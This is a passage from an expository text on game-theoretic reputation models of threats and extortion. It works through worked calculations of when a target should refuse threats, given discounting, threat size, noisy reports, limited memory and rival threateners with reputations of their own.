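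Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, prove a much more general version of this. By varying the odd type that players suspect, they can obtain in long finite games every outcome that the folk theorem allows in endless ones, even if the probability of that type is as small as one likes. Wolitzky sketches a simple version, in which each player might be following a rule of keeping to some pattern until anyone departs from it, and then switching permanently to the equilibrium of a single round. An ordinary player keeps to the pattern for most of the game, because departing from it would forfeit what they would gain if the others are following the rule.

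Kreps and Wilson had already suspected that a clever choice of doubt could produce any desired result. If so, they wrote, the analysis depends on how one chooses the doubt, and "nothing in the theory of games will help one to do this."

The objection rightly warns against assuming that reputation follows from rationality alone. But it is weaker for threats than for repeated games in general. Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem concerns players who all stay for the whole game, whereas each threatener in the basic model appears only once. Fudenberg and Maskin also accept that one can argue for or against an outcome by asking how believable the odd type behind it is. It is much more natural to suspect that a target refuses every threat than that it refuses every second one.

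The type that always refuses also doesn't have to be the only one the threateners suspect. Milgrom and Roberts show that they could also suspect, for every value of k, that the target will refuse until k encounters remain and then yield. The equilibrium would be much the same, as long as the probability of a target that always refuses didn't vanish. Wolitzky describes a similar result for a very patient player in an endless series of encounters. Whatever other types are possible, the player can secure a good payoff if one of the possible types is the one it would most like to resemble, which for a target of threats is the type that always refuses.

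### What the threateners have to doubt

Another complaint is that resolute types are irrational, so a theory of rational choice shouldn't depend on them. Weinstein and Yildiz (2016), in *Reputation without commitment in finitely repeated games*, show how to do without them. For any type bound to follow a fixed plan, they construct a "twin" that is free to choose and maximises its total payoff, but whose only reasonable plan is that same one. The twin is unsure of its own payoffs, and it follows the plan because of what it expects to learn from the other players' moves and how it expects them to reward it. Replacing the bound types with their twins leaves the ordinary players facing the same strategic problem.

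The construction is elaborate, and Weinstein and Yildiz see it as a limitation that it relies on players who don't know their own payoffs. Modelling threats doesn't require this complexity, because a resolute target does the same thing every time, and a simple difference in preferences is enough to explain that, as in Kreps and Wilson's model.

The difference in preferences has to be large enough, though. Weinstein and Yildiz also prove that reputation has no effect in finite games that players can solve by repeatedly eliminating inferior moves, if everyone knows that the payoffs in each round are close to the original ones. Backward induction gives a similar result for threats. If everyone knows that any possible target would lose by refusing the last threat, reputation gives no protection in any encounter, however uncertain the threateners are about the size of the loss.

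Uncertainty about the size of the loss can have a larger effect in an endless series. *Trust and Betrayals* (Pei, 2020) analyses a patient seller who meets one buyer after another. Every type of seller would gain by cheating a buyer who trusts it, and the buyers don't know how much it would gain. This uncertainty can let every type except the least tempted do better than it could if the buyers knew its type. But there are also equilibria in which no type does better than it would without trust.

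In a series with a known end, then, doubt can deter threateners who think a resolute target is very unlikely, as long as they believe one could exist. A target gains nothing by persuading them that refusing would hurt it only half as much as they had thought if they are still certain that refusing would be worse for it than giving in. It gains much more by giving them even a slight reason to suspect that it would rather take the harm than give in.

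## Weighing one large threat against all later ones

A causal reasoner that can deter later threateners still has to decide whether deterring them is worth the harm it would suffer now. In Kreps and Wilson's main model this decision is easy, because every threat is the same size and the target cares as much about a distant loss as about an immediate one. Real targets may care less about later encounters or doubt that there will be many. They may also face one threat that is far larger than any they expect later.

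### How patient the target must be

The discount factor d is the weight, between 0 and 1, that the target gives to the next encounter relative to the present one. The encounter after that has weight d², and so on. A low d can mean that the target is impatient, or that it may have no more encounters. *Reputation Effects under Short Memories* (2022) uses the second meaning, in a game that ends after each period with probability 1 - d.

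A causal reasoner should refuse if the extra harm from refusing now is smaller than the discounted value of the later threats that refusing prevents. Suppose that in an endless series, one refusal would deter all later threats and yielding once would invite them all. Under the standard payoffs, refusing costs 1 now and gains a in every later encounter. Those gains are worth

da + d²a + d³a + ... = da/(1 - d).

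This is at least 1 when d is at least 1/(1 + a). With a = 2, the threshold is only 1/3, so even a fairly impatient target should refuse.

The threshold of 1/(a + 1) follows directly from the standard payoffs, and Kreps and Wilson find the same one when they add discounting to their finite series. If d is below it, the ordinary type yields to the first threat it receives. Threateners can work this out, so they make threats whenever they think the probability of a resolute target is below b, as in a single encounter. A one-in-a-thousand chance that the target is resolute then gives it no protection, however long the series is.

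If d is above 1/a, the equilibrium is the same as without discounting, except that indifferent threateners hold back with a different probability. Between the two values, early threateners still hold back, but play near the end is more complicated, probably because deterring only the next threat is worth da, which is less than 1 in this range. With a = 2 and d = 0.4, deterring one threat is worth 0.8 and deterring two is worth 1.12, so refusing is worthwhile only if at least two more encounters remain.

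### A threat larger than the rest

Suppose the present threat is S times the usual size, so refusing it leaves the target S units worse off than yielding. If later threats are of the usual size, refusing is worthwhile only if S is at most da/(1 - d). With a = 2 and d = 0.9, the limit is 18. Kreps and Wilson don't consider threats of unequal size, so this limit and the examples based on it extend their payoffs and are not published results.

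If S is 10, the target loses 10 by refusing and protects later gains worth 18, so it should refuse. If S is 30, the target would lose 30 to protect the same 18, so it should yield. It knows that more threats will follow, but together they would hurt it less than this one.

S measures how much worse refusing is for the target than yielding, which can be small even when the threatened harm is large. If a threatener demands something worth 95 units to the target and threatens 100 units of damage, S is only 5. Raising the demand without increasing the harm makes refusing more attractive.

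The limit also depends on the size of later threats. Suppose one in ten of them will be 30 times the usual size, like the present one. The average later threat is then 3.9 times the usual size, and the limit rises from 18 to about 70, provided that refusing now would deter large threats as well as small ones. The target should therefore yield to a threat of size 30 if it is a rare exception, but refuse if similar threats are likely to follow.

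The limit rises steeply as d approaches 1. With a = 2, it is 2 when d is 0.5, 18 when d is 0.9 and 198 when d is 0.99. A target that cannot tell whether it will face ten more threats or a hundred can therefore only roughly estimate how large a threat it should refuse.

### When refusing may destroy the target

Some threats would destroy the target if carried out. Let s be the probability that the target survives a refusal. The target benefits from deterring later threats only if it survives, so the limit on S falls to sda/(1 - d). S must now include everything the target would lose by being destroyed, except the gains from deterring later threats, which the limit already counts.

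Suppose S is 12. A target that is sure to survive should refuse, because the limit is 18. If it has an even chance of surviving, the limit is 9 and it should yield. If it has no chance of surviving, the limit is 0, and its own future gives it no reason to refuse, however many threateners are watching.

The calculation assumes that the target cares only about threats against itself, but causal decision theory also counts effects on anyone else the agent cares about. An official who expects to be killed for refusing may still have a causal reason to refuse if refusing would deter threats against their country.

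Treisman (2004) points out in *Rational Appeasement* that giving in is never rational when a challenger is trying to destroy its adversary in a single round. Yielding then saves little or nothing, so S is close to zero or even negative, and the target may have reason to refuse even without a reputation to protect.

Reputation can still be valuable to an actor that might not survive. In *Reputation in Repeated Global Games of Regime Change with Exit* (2024), a regime faces repeated revolts, and the game ends if one succeeds. After each failed revolt, the regime chooses how severely to punish the rebels, though punishing them lowers its own payoff. A later version of the paper, *Reputation and Risk in Regimes* (2024), shows that a particular kind of uncertainty about payoffs among potential rebels can help the regime secure its Stackelberg payoff, the most it could get by committing in advance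 to one action that others know and respond to. But the regime punishes rebels only after it has survived their revolt, so it is in an easier position than a target that must risk destruction to refuse a threat.

### Saving the largest threat for last

In a series with a known end, the target has fewer later threats to deter as the end approaches. The table shows the largest S worth refusing if a refusal would deter all the remaining threats, with a = 2 and d = 0.9.

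| Encounters after this one | Largest S worth refusing |
|---|---|
| 20 | 15.8 |
| 10 | 11.7 |
| 5 | 7.4 |
| 1 | 1.8 |
| 0 | 0 |

These figures are upper limits, since a single refusal may not deter every later threat. In Kreps and Wilson's equilibrium, for example, refusing a threat near the end of the game only sometimes deters the next one.

The target should refuse a threat of size 12 when twenty encounters are still to come, but yield when only ten are. A threatener that can choose when to make its largest threat therefore has a reason to wait until few encounters remain. An ordinary target yields to a threat of any size in the last encounter, and the same is true of a one-shot threat. The target has no later encounters to protect, so the limit is 0 however patient it is and however much it values being left alone.

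The threatener sometimes does better by making its largest threat early than by saving it. If S is above the limit from the start, the threatener can succeed immediately. Under Kreps and Wilson's assumptions, conceding would show that the target was ordinary, so smaller threats would succeed afterwards. Saving the largest threat can also make the target more willing to refuse earlier ones, if it thinks refusing them might deter the last.

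A target would prefer to face its largest threat early, when it still has a long future to protect. *Managing Reputation Incentives* (Nicat, 2022) finds a similar preference in an agent that deals a finite number of times with a principal who is unsure what the agent wants. If the agent can choose how to divide the stakes between periods, it prefers to start with large stakes and gradually reduce them. In a related model from *gradualism in a principal agent interaction* (2021), the principal keeps hiring the agent only while it behaves well, and the agent's incentive to do so depends on how the stakes are spread over time.

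These models are about earning trust, so they apply to threats only by analogy. The same is true of *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985), which describes when an agent does better to "cash in" on a reputation for reliability. A target does something similar when it yields to an exceptionally large threat, because it avoids a heavy loss now but damages its reputation.

### What observers learn from threats of different sizes

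The limit of 18 assumes that yielding once invites every later threat. Treisman argues that an actor can give in at one level of stakes without losing its reputation at another. If even a resolute actor would give in to a particular threat, giving in doesn't show that an actor is weak. In one of Treisman's examples, US concessions to a nuclear-armed North Korea wouldn't show that the United States lacked the resolve to fight countries without nuclear weapons.

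If observers reason this way, the target has even less reason to refuse a very large threat. Giving in wouldn't damage the target's reputation for refusing ordinary threats, so refusing would gain it much less than 18. But anyone able to make a similarly large threat would learn that it will probably work.

Treisman also considers what happens when fighting uses up resources that the target will need later. In his model, two challengers decide in turn whether to challenge a central power, and each pays the centre an amount t if it doesn't challenge. Each side loses k in a fight, and a strong centre that fights also collects t. With k = 1 and an 80% prior probability that the centre is strong, a weak centre can deter the second challenger by always being ready to fight the first, provided t is between 1 and 4. If t is below 1, even a strong centre would lose more by fighting than it collected.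 If t is above 4, the second challenger has too much to gain for the centre's reputation to deter it reliably.

If fighting the first challenger cuts by a third what a strong centre can collect from the second, the range in which reputation can deter the second challenger shrinks to between 1.5 and about 1.7. If the cut is a half, no such range exists. When fighting weakens the centre in this way, giving in to the first challenger may deter the second more effectively, because the centre keeps enough strength to fight. With the one-third cut, this is possible when t is between 1 and 3. A target should therefore check whether refusing one threat would leave it too weak to refuse the next.

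When stakes vary over time, the hardest tests matter most for reputation. Gryglewicz and Kolb (2022), in *Dynamic signaling with stochastic stakes*, analyse an agent that repeatedly decides whether to continue or quit for good. Its payoff from continuing rises with its reputation and with publicly observed stakes that change at random. Continuing is hardest when the stakes are low, because the agent gains least from it. A strong agent always continues, while a weak one continues for certain only if the stakes are high enough.

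The agent's reputation improves only when it continues at stakes that are lower than ever before and low enough that a weak agent might have quit. It then has a better reputation to protect, so it also continues at any later stakes above that level. Gryglewicz and Kolb note that an observer might think the agent was falling for the sunk cost fallacy.

If the same reasoning applies to threats, a target gains little by refusing a trivial one, since an ordinary type would refuse it too. The target would improve its reputation by refusing a threat that is harder to resist than any it has refused before. But the comparison is imperfect, because the stakes in Gryglewicz and Kolb's model change by chance, whereas a threatener can choose how strong a threat to make.

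### How many threats the target may have to refuse

The basic test assumed that one refusal would deter everyone. *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player* (Levine and Fudenberg, 1989) proves a result that covers a target that may have to refuse several times. A long-lived player meets a series of opponents, each of whom plays once and sees all earlier play. The opponents think that the player might always take the action it would most like to commit to. When d is close to 1, the player's average payoff in any Nash equilibrium is at least close to its Stackelberg payoff.

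For a target of threats, the Stackelberg action is to refuse, which gives a payoff of *a* per encounter. If the target is patient enough and threateners think it might be resolute, the endless series no longer has an equilibrium in which everyone makes threats and the target always yields.

Manea (2016), in *Reputation*, gives a short proof. Applied to threats, it uses the same step as Kreps and Wilson's argument about their finite series, where each refusal multiplies the belief that the target is resolute by at least 1/b. After n refusals, this belief is at least p0/b^n. It cannot exceed 1, so the number of threats is at most

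ln p0 / ln b.

With p0 = 1/1000 and b = 1/2, this is just under ten, so the limit is again nine threats.

Levine and Fudenberg's result is more general than Kreps and Wilson's because it covers every Nash equilibrium, and in Manea's version the opponents may also suspect many other types. The target can change threateners' minds with a limited number of refusals, even if they start out convinced that it will yield.

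Levine and Fudenberg warn that their result needs modifying when the players don't move simultaneously, because observers may be unable to tell different strategies apart. For example, if nobody makes a threat, nobody sees whether the target would have refused. This doesn't undermine the limit on the number of threats, because the target gets its best payoff, a, in an encounter without a threat, even though threateners learn nothing from it.

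The result depends more on how observers interpret what they see. Vong (2026), in *The fragility of reputation effects*, shows that when observers see only noisy signs of the player's conduct, even a very slight mistaken bias against attributing those signs to commitment can eliminate the benefit of reputation.

### What those refusals cost

Levine and Fudenberg's result concerns the average payoff over an endless series. As d approaches 1, the losses from nine refusals make almost no difference to that average, but the target still has to bear them. Manea gives a lower limit on the average payoff, which assumes that all the losses come at the beginning. If the target has to refuse N threats before everyone else holds back, its average payoff under the standard payoffs is at least

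d^N × a - (1 - d^N).

With a = 2 and N = 9, the limit is 1.74 when d is 0.99, but only 0.16 when d is 0.9. A target that always yields may get 0, so refusing is sure to do better only if d^N is above 1/(1 + a). When N is 1, this is the basic test's threshold for d. The last column of the table applies this condition with a = 2.

| Prior p0 | b | Most threats the target must refuse | d must exceed |
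|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1/2 | 3 | 0.69 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/4 | 4 | 0.76 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1/2 | 9 | 0.89 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 1/2 | 19 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9/10 | 65 | 0.98 |

These are worst cases. In a long series of the kind Kreps and Wilson describe, the early threateners hold back without seeing a refusal. But a target that relies on the general result must be prepared to suffer this many executed threats.

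Nine executed threats against a chain store mean nine price wars, which a large firm may be able to afford, but for a state threatened with war they could mean nine wars. If the state had a 90% chance of surviving each war, its chance of surviving all nine would be 39%. If it had an even chance each time, its chance of surviving all nine would be about 1 in 500. When executed threats are this destructive, the target needs threateners to believe in its resolve before the first serious threat arrives. If they already think the probability that the target is resolute is above b, they won't make a threat.

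### When someone subsidises the threateners

A third party can change this calculation by rewarding threateners. *Equilibrium behaviors in repeated games* (Li and Pei, 2021) examines how subsidies to potential entrants affect a very patient incumbent firm. A large subsidy makes the incumbent stop fighting, but a small one makes it fight more often, at least in the equilibrium where it fights least.

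In their version of the game, the incumbent and the entrant move at the same time. Fighting therefore includes keeping prices low when nobody enters, which costs the incumbent a fraction c of its payoff from an unchallenged market. Entrants stay out only if they expect the incumbent to fight with probability at least b. The lowest frequency with which it fights in any equilibrium, giving earlier periods more weight, is

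(1 - c)b / (1 - cb).

If b is 1/2 and c is 0.2, the incumbent fights at least 44% of the time. Subsidizing every entrant has the same effect as increasing b by the amount of the subsidy. A subsidy of 0.3 therefore raises the minimum to 76%, and one of 0.45 raises it to 94%. If the subsidy is above 0.5, entrants gain by entering even when the incumbent fights. They always enter, so the incumbent has nothing to gain by fighting and never does.

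The minimum rises at first because the incumbent has to fight more often to keep subsidised entrants out. Even without a subsidy, the minimum is below 100%, so a patient player with a good reputation doesn't necessarily fight every time. Levine and Fudenberg's result guarantees the player's average payoff but doesn't determine what it does in each encounter.

A sponsor that covers part of a threatener's losses would similarly make it harder to build a reputation for refusing. With p0 = 1/1000, the target might have to refuse up to nine threats when b is 0.5, 30 when b is 0.8, and 134 when b is 0.95. If the sponsor more than covers the loss from a refused threat, refusing no longer deters anyone, and a causal reasoner with the standard payoffs yields.

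## Checking whether refusals are seen and remembered

If later threateners never learn that a causal reasoner refused, the refusal can't deter them, so the reasoner yields no matter how patient it is or how many threats are still to come. The only exception is when the same threatener may return, because it saw the reply itself.

Most refusals are neither fully public nor fully secret. Let m be the probability that later threateners learn how the target replied. If they don't learn, they act as they would have acted anyway. Refusing a threat of size S is therefore worthwhile only if S is at most

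m × da/(1 - d).

With a = 2 and d = 0.9, the limit is 18 when everyone finds out. Suppose a company receives a threat of size 5. If there is an even chance that its reply will become known, the limit is 9 and it should refuse. If the chance is one in five, the limit is 3.6 and it should yield. The company breaks even when this chance, m, is 5/18, or about 28%. Like the limit for threats of unequal size, this formula extends the standard payoffs and is not a published result.

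### When reports may be wrong

Threateners may hear a false report of how a target replied. In Kreps and Wilson's example, the first refusal raises the threateners' belief that the target is resolute from 0.1 to 0.25, and yielding lowers it to 0. If one report in ten is wrong, a reported refusal raises the belief only to 0.21, because some of these reports are about targets that yielded. A report of yielding lowers it to 0.02 instead of 0, because a resolute target's refusal could have been misreported.

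*Maintaining a Reputation when Strategies are Imperfectly Observed* (1992) extends Levine and Fudenberg's result about patient players to noisy reports. The reports must identify the player's strategy statistically, meaning that different strategies produce reports in different proportions. In the example, refusal is reported 90% of the time if the target always refuses and 10% of the time if it always yields, so a long enough record distinguishes the two strategies.

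The result holds because threateners cannot keep being surprised. If the target always refuses, they eventually expect the kind of reports a resolute target produces, even if they never learn which type the target is.

The proof in *Marginal Reputation* (Luo and Wolitzky, 2025) uses an inequality that shows how long this can take. It measures the error in a threatener's expectations by relative entropy, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution predicts outcomes drawn from another. If the target always behaves like the resolute type, the expected sum of these errors over the whole series is at most ln(1/p0).

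Every threat uses up some of that total. With b = 1/2, a threatener goes ahead only if it thinks refusal is no more likely than not, so it also expects a report of refusal with probability 1/2 at most. If a fraction e of reports are wrong, the true probability is 1 - e. The error is then at least

D = (1 - e) ln(2(1 - e)) + e ln(2e),

and the expected number of threats is at most ln(1/p0)/D. When no reports are wrong, this gives the earlier limit of nine for a prior of 1/1000. The table applies the formula to noisier reports, with a = 2. The last column shows how patient the target must be for constant refusal to be sure to beat a payoff of 0.

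| Share of reports that are wrong | Most threats to expect | d must exceed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 9 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 19 | 0.94 |
| 20% | 36 | 0.97 |
| 30% | 84 | 0.987 |
| 40% | 343 | 0.997 |

A patient target that can survive many executed threats can tolerate a small error rate in reports. When reports are only slightly better than guesses, the general result still holds, but few real targets could safely rely on it.

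### How a reputation wears out

Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2004) seem to reach the opposite conclusion in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations*. In their model, a long-lived player again meets opponents who each play once and see only noisy reports of its conduct. If the player is ordinary, its opponents almost surely learn this eventually, in every Nash equilibrium and however patient the player is.

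They assume that every report is possible whatever the player does, and that enough reports would identify any fixed action. They also assume that the opponents have a single best reply to the action the player wants to be known for, and that this action and reply would not be an equilibrium if the game were played only once.

Suppose threateners put the chance that a target is resolute at 1/2 and expect even an ordinary target to refuse 99% of the time. If one report in ten is wrong, a report of yielding is far more likely to be a mistake than a real lapse, and it lowers the probability they give to the target being resolute only from 0.50 to 0.48. The ordinary target can therefore yield once with almost no damage to its reputation, so it does. It will face the same choice again later. If it yields to one threat in a hundred, it will be reported as yielding 10.8% of the time, compared with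 10% for a resolute target, and threateners will notice the difference over enough encounters.

Cripps and colleagues find that permanent reputations are possible when opponents see everything, because a single lapse would expose the player, which gives it a reason never to lapse.

The 1992 result concerns the player's average payoff, calculated at the start, as d approaches 1. Cripps and colleagues instead fix d and ask what happens in the distant future. When d is 0.99, the first 500 encounters carry more than 99% of the weight in the average. If the target loses its reputation after that, its expected payoff at the start hardly changes, so both results can be true of the same target.

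The collapse isn't a mistake on the target's part either. Wolitzky (2024), in *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, explains that the player could secure nearly its Stackelberg payoff by never lapsing, but lapses occasionally because this is better still. A causal reasoner at the start of a long series can therefore have a valuable reputation even when reports are noisy. But someone who meets a target late in the series may find little of it left. Cripps and colleagues think this long-run outcome matters because analysts often don't know how long a relationship has lasted.

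The theorem does not apply directly to the threat game. When a threatener holds back, there is no reply to report, so nobody learns anything about the target. Cripps and colleagues' assumptions also exclude games like this one, where refusing and holding back form a Nash equilibrium of the single encounter, though an imperfect one. A target that nobody threatens cannot wear out its reputation. The argument becomes relevant if some threats keep arriving, for example because a few threateners are reckless or misinformed. The target can then yield to some of them and blame the reports of its yielding on error.

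Turnover can preserve a reputation, because threateners who know that the target may have changed never become certain that it is ordinary. The target can therefore always rebuild its reputation by refusing. Wolitzky describes a result by Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson in which the target's type has a small, constant chance of being redrawn, as when a government or a company's management changes. At any point in the game, the target can then secure what it could have secured at the start with a prior equal to p0 multiplied by that chance. If p0 is 1/1000 and the chance is 1/100, the effective prior is 1/100,000. With 10% of reports wrong, this raises the upper limit on the expected number of threats from 19 to about 31.

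### When newcomers see only part of the record

Records can also be accurate but incomplete. Pei (2020), in *Reputation Building under Observational Learning*, considers a seller whose buyers each see how all earlier buyers acted, but see the seller's conduct only in the last K encounters. For any K, and however patient the seller is, some equilibria give the seller no more than its worst equilibrium payoff from a single encounter. The same is true if each buyer asks a limited number of randomly chosen predecessors about the seller. Pei assumes that buyer and seller move simultaneously, that each has a unique best reply to every action of the other, and that the single encounter has an equilibrium in which neither randomises.

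Patience doesn't help the seller because buyers can respond more weakly to a patient seller and still give it a reason to behave well. Suppose that supplying high quality to a distrustful buyer lowers the seller's payoff by 1 but gives it some chance of winning trust, which would raise its payoff by 2 in every later encounter. With d = 0.9, a chance of about 1 in 18 is enough to make the seller willing to supply high quality. With d = 0.99, about 1 in 198 is enough. If buyers respond this weakly, trust arrives so late that it adds almost nothing to the seller's average payoff.

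A target faces a corresponding danger when everyone knows who has made threats but few know how it replied. Threateners who see others still making threats may conclude that threats work, and one refusal that only a few of them hear about may not change their minds.

In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei gets a much more favourable result by changing what new buyers see. Each buyer learns only how many times the seller took each action in the last K encounters. They don't see the order of those actions, other buyers' choices or how long the game has lasted. A patient seller can then secure approximately its commitment payoff in every equilibrium, even if K is 1.

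This result holds only if good conduct costs the seller less when buyers trust it than when they don't. A seller willing to rebuild a lost record among distrustful buyers would have been even more willing to keep its record while they still trusted it. The seller therefore never gives up a clean record planning to restore it later, so buyers can rely on even a short clean record.

A target is in a similar position if it has to prepare its refusal before it knows whether a threat will come. Preparing might lower its payoff by 0.2 when nobody makes a threat, while refusing lowers it by 1 when somebody does. But Pei's model has simultaneous moves, so it doesn't fit a target that can wait for the threat before deciding.

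A longer memory can make the seller less reliable. Buyers who see one lapse in the last K encounters may put the chance of a lapse this time at only 1/K. If K is 20, that chance is 5%, which may be too low to put buyers off, so the seller can lapse once every twenty encounters and keep their trust. If K is 2, the chance is 50%. Pei finds that buyers do nearly as well as possible in every equilibrium only when K is below a cutoff.

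By analogy, a threatener with b = 1/2 would still hold back from threatening a target that yields once in twenty encounters. Occasional yielding doesn't necessarily ruin the reputation of a target with a long record, if observers treat it as a lapse. In Kreps and Wilson's model, they instead treat it as proof that the target is ordinary.

### When the record doesn't show why the target refused

A target that everyone leaves alone cannot correct others' mistaken beliefs about how it would reply. This can harm the target if it also wants to attract offers. Suppose a company refuses extortion but would accept a fair settlement of a legal dispute. A claimant who thinks the company rejects everything never makes an offer and so never discovers the mistake.

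The 1992 theorem allows for such mistakes. Wolitzky explains that it lets opponents hold any belief that fits the outcomes they observe, including false beliefs about moves that nobody has reached. The theorem guarantees only the payoff the player would get under the least favourable of these beliefs, and that payoff can be very low.

Luo and Wolitzky study this problem in a deterrence game. Each opponent decides whether to attack a long-lived defender. The defender gets a private and sometimes wrong signal of whether it was attacked, then decides whether to fight. Later opponents see whether it fought but not the signal it received. If it fought half the time, they cannot tell whether it was responding to attacks or fighting at random, and only a defender that responds to attacks deters them.

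Opponents can still infer when the defender is likely to fight from its incentives. For any given number of fights, a rational defender prefers to fight when doing so reduces its payoff least. Suppose the signal is right 90% of the time, a quiet period without a fight is worth 1, and fighting reduces the defender's payoff by 0.6 after an attack signal and by 0.8 after a quiet signal. Opponents can then infer that the defender fights when it detects attacks. A patient defender therefore secures an average payoff of at least about 0.9 in every equilibrium, whatever the prior probability that it is committed to this strategy.

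If fighting after a quiet signal would lower its payoff by only 0.3, a rational defender would rather fight when it detects no attack. Opponents therefore don't take its fights as a sign that it punishes attacks, and they attack. When they think commitment is unlikely, the defender gets only about 0.64, which is what it would get if everyone attacked and it never fought. The 1992 theorem guarantees the defender the same payoff in both cases, only 0.1.

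The unfavourable case may be the common one for a target of threats. Refusing an ordinary request often does the target little harm, while refusing a committed threat brings punishment. If observers see only that the target has refused many demands, they may suspect that it refuses harmless requests but gives in to real threats. The comparison is loose, since Luo and Wolitzky's defender inflicts the punishment instead of suffering it. But it suggests that a target should make known which of the demands it refused were threats. If a threatener carries out its threat in public, observers may be able to tell from the damage.

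Observers may also suspect that the target follows some other fixed rule. Suppose an attacker gets 2 from an unresisted attack, 0 from a resisted one, 1 from peace and -1 if the defender fights without cause. Some defenders might be committed to fighting when they detect an attack, and others to fighting 10% of the time regardless. If opponents think a committed defender is 90% likely to follow the first rule, Luo and Wolitzky's formula guarantees a patient defender an average of about 0.69 in the favourable case. If they think it is 62.5% likely or less, the guarantee falls to 0.1. Opponents therefore have to consider the right kind of commitment much more likely than others that would produce a similar record.

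### Leaks, proof and new identities

When estimating m, a target should count only the people who might threaten it later. News of a refusal deters no one if it reaches thousands of customers but no future extortionists. Publicity may still be worth paying for. Suppose the company faces a threat of size 5, and later threateners will go ahead unless they hear of a refusal. If only one in five would hear, the company should yield. If an announcement raised this to one in two, refusing would be worth 4 units more than yielding (9 - 5), so the company could spend up to 4 on the announcement.

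The chance that yielding leaks can differ from the chance that a refusal does. Let m now be the probability that later threateners learn of a refusal, z the probability that they learn of yielding, and h the probability that a threatener who hears nothing holds back. If a known refusal always deters and known yielding never does, refusing raises the probability that a later threatener holds back by

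m(1 - h) + zh.

Multiplying this by da/(1 - d) gives the largest S worth refusing. Suppose refusals become known 90% of the time and yielding only 10% of the time. A target that threateners expect to yield, with h = 0.1, should refuse threats up to size 14.8, because a known refusal would change their minds. A target that they already expect to refuse, with h = 0.9, should refuse only up to 3.2, because its yielding would probably go unnoticed and leave its reputation intact.

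Threateners can follow the same reasoning. If they know a target can pay in secret, they have less reason to believe it refuses, and h will fall. A respected target may therefore benefit from disclosure rules that would expose any payment it made. The target then has more to lose by yielding, and threateners who know this are less likely to test it.

The target may also need to prove that it refused. Its own announcement is weak evidence, because a target that had paid might make the same one. In Pei's work on observational learning, a seller with two possible actions can secure its commitment payoff in every equilibrium if and only if buyers may receive a signal that low quality could never produce. Pei suggests that a regulator could inspect a small share of products and give the good ones certificates that cannot be forged. Telling buyers only which of the inspected products were bad would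 not work.

These buyers see evidence about the product they are about to buy, whereas a threatener usually has only evidence about past replies. A target could come closest to matching this by proving its current position, for example with a legal bar on paying that anyone can verify. Evidence of past refusals, such as visible damage from an executed threat or an audit showing that no money left the company, can still help threateners judge what the target will do next.

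A target's record protects it only as long as threateners can connect the record to the target. Suppose a clean name protects future gains worth 18, and taking a new name loses the target 3. If threateners treat a new name like a clean old one, a target that yields can change its name and start again. Yielding then loses it 3 instead of 18, so it should refuse only threats of size 3 or less.

Threateners who know that targets can easily change names will be less likely to think that a name without a history belongs to a resolute target. If ten of a hundred targets are resolute, and the other ninety each yield once and take a new name, only 10 of the 190 names ever used belong to resolute targets. A threatener who meets an unfamiliar name and cannot tell when it was created should therefore put the chance of a resolute target at about 5% instead of 10%. The chance keeps falling if the ordinary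 targets change names every time they yield. Even a genuine newcomer then has to refuse more threats before anyone believes it is resolute. It could avoid some of this by using an identity that would be expensive to abandon, such as a licensed business with a long lease.

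## Allowing for a threatener with its own reputation to protect

So far, the target has known what each threatener stood to gain or lose, so only the target has had a reputation. A threatener that keeps returning to the same target, as a ransomware group or a hostage taker might, can have a reputation too. If the target believes the threats will continue however often it refuses, refusing seems pointless. Even a threatener that loses each time the target refuses then has a reason to keep making threats.

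### A contest between two reputations

Kreps and Wilson model this with one target and one threatener who meet repeatedly. The target is ordinary or resolute, as before. An ordinary threatener has b below 1, so it loses when the target refuses. A resolute threatener has b above 1, so it gains from making a threat even if the target refuses. Each side knows its own type but not the other's.

In the equilibrium they describe, resolute targets always refuse and resolute threateners always make threats, so the first side to give in shows that it is ordinary. If the target yields, it faces a threat in every remaining encounter and yields each time, as in Selten's game. If the threatener holds back, only the target still has a reputation, and the threatener makes no more threats until almost the end. Economists call this a war of attrition, in which each side keeps taking losses in the hope that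 the other will give in first.

The exact solution is very laborious, so Kreps and Wilson make the encounters smaller and more frequent until the contest becomes continuous. Let t be the time left, measured in encounters of the original size. While the contest lasts, an ordinary target loses 1 per unit of time and an ordinary threatener loses 1 - b. If the threatener gives in, the target gets a × t from the rest of the series. If the target gives in, the threatener gets b × t.

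Suppose a is 2, b is 1/2 and 100 encounters remain. The target would get 200 if the threatener gave in, so it is just willing to lose 1 per encounter if the threatener has a 1/200 chance of giving in at each one. The threatener would get 50 if the target gave in, so it is just willing to lose 1/2 per encounter if the target's chance of giving in is 1/100. With 25 encounters left, there is less to win, so these chances have to rise to 1/50 and 1/25. In equilibrium, each ordinary type gives in just often enough to keep the other willing to continue.

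### The square of beliefs

Kreps and Wilson draw the contest as a square. The horizontal axis shows p, the threatener's probability that the target is resolute. The vertical axis shows q, which now stands for the target's probability that the threatener is resolute. On the bottom edge, the target knows that the threatener is ordinary, so the target is safe. On the left edge, the threatener knows that the target is ordinary, so the target yields every time. A curve runs from the bottom left corner to the top right:

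q = p^c, where c = b/((1 - b)a).

Below the curve, the threatener has the weaker reputation, so an ordinary threatener may give in at the start, which moves play to the bottom edge. If it makes a threat anyway, q rises to the curve. Above the curve, the target has the weaker reputation and may yield at the start. If it refuses, p rises to the curve. Both beliefs then rise along the curve until one side gives in.

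With a = 2 and b = 1/2, c is 1/2, so q on the curve is the square root of p. Suppose the series is 100 encounters long, p starts at 4% and q at 5%. When p is 4%, q on the curve is 20%, so the threatener starts well below the curve. It gives in immediately with probability 75%, averaged over both types. If it doesn't, q jumps from 5% to 20% and the war of attrition begins.

After 75 encounters of fighting, p has reached 16% and q 40%. Once a contest starts, it has a one-in-eight chance of lasting this long, and by then the target has lost 75 and the threatener 37.5. Both beliefs reach 100% when four encounters remain. Any ordinary type has given in by then, so if the fight is still going on, both sides are resolute.

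### Which side gains

In this example, an ordinary target can expect 75% of the 200 it would get if nobody ever threatened it. This expected payoff comes entirely from the chance that the threatener gives in at the start. Once play reaches the curve, both ordinary types have an expected payoff of 0, because their expected losses from fighting cancel out their expected gains. The table shows how the result depends on the starting beliefs when a = 2.

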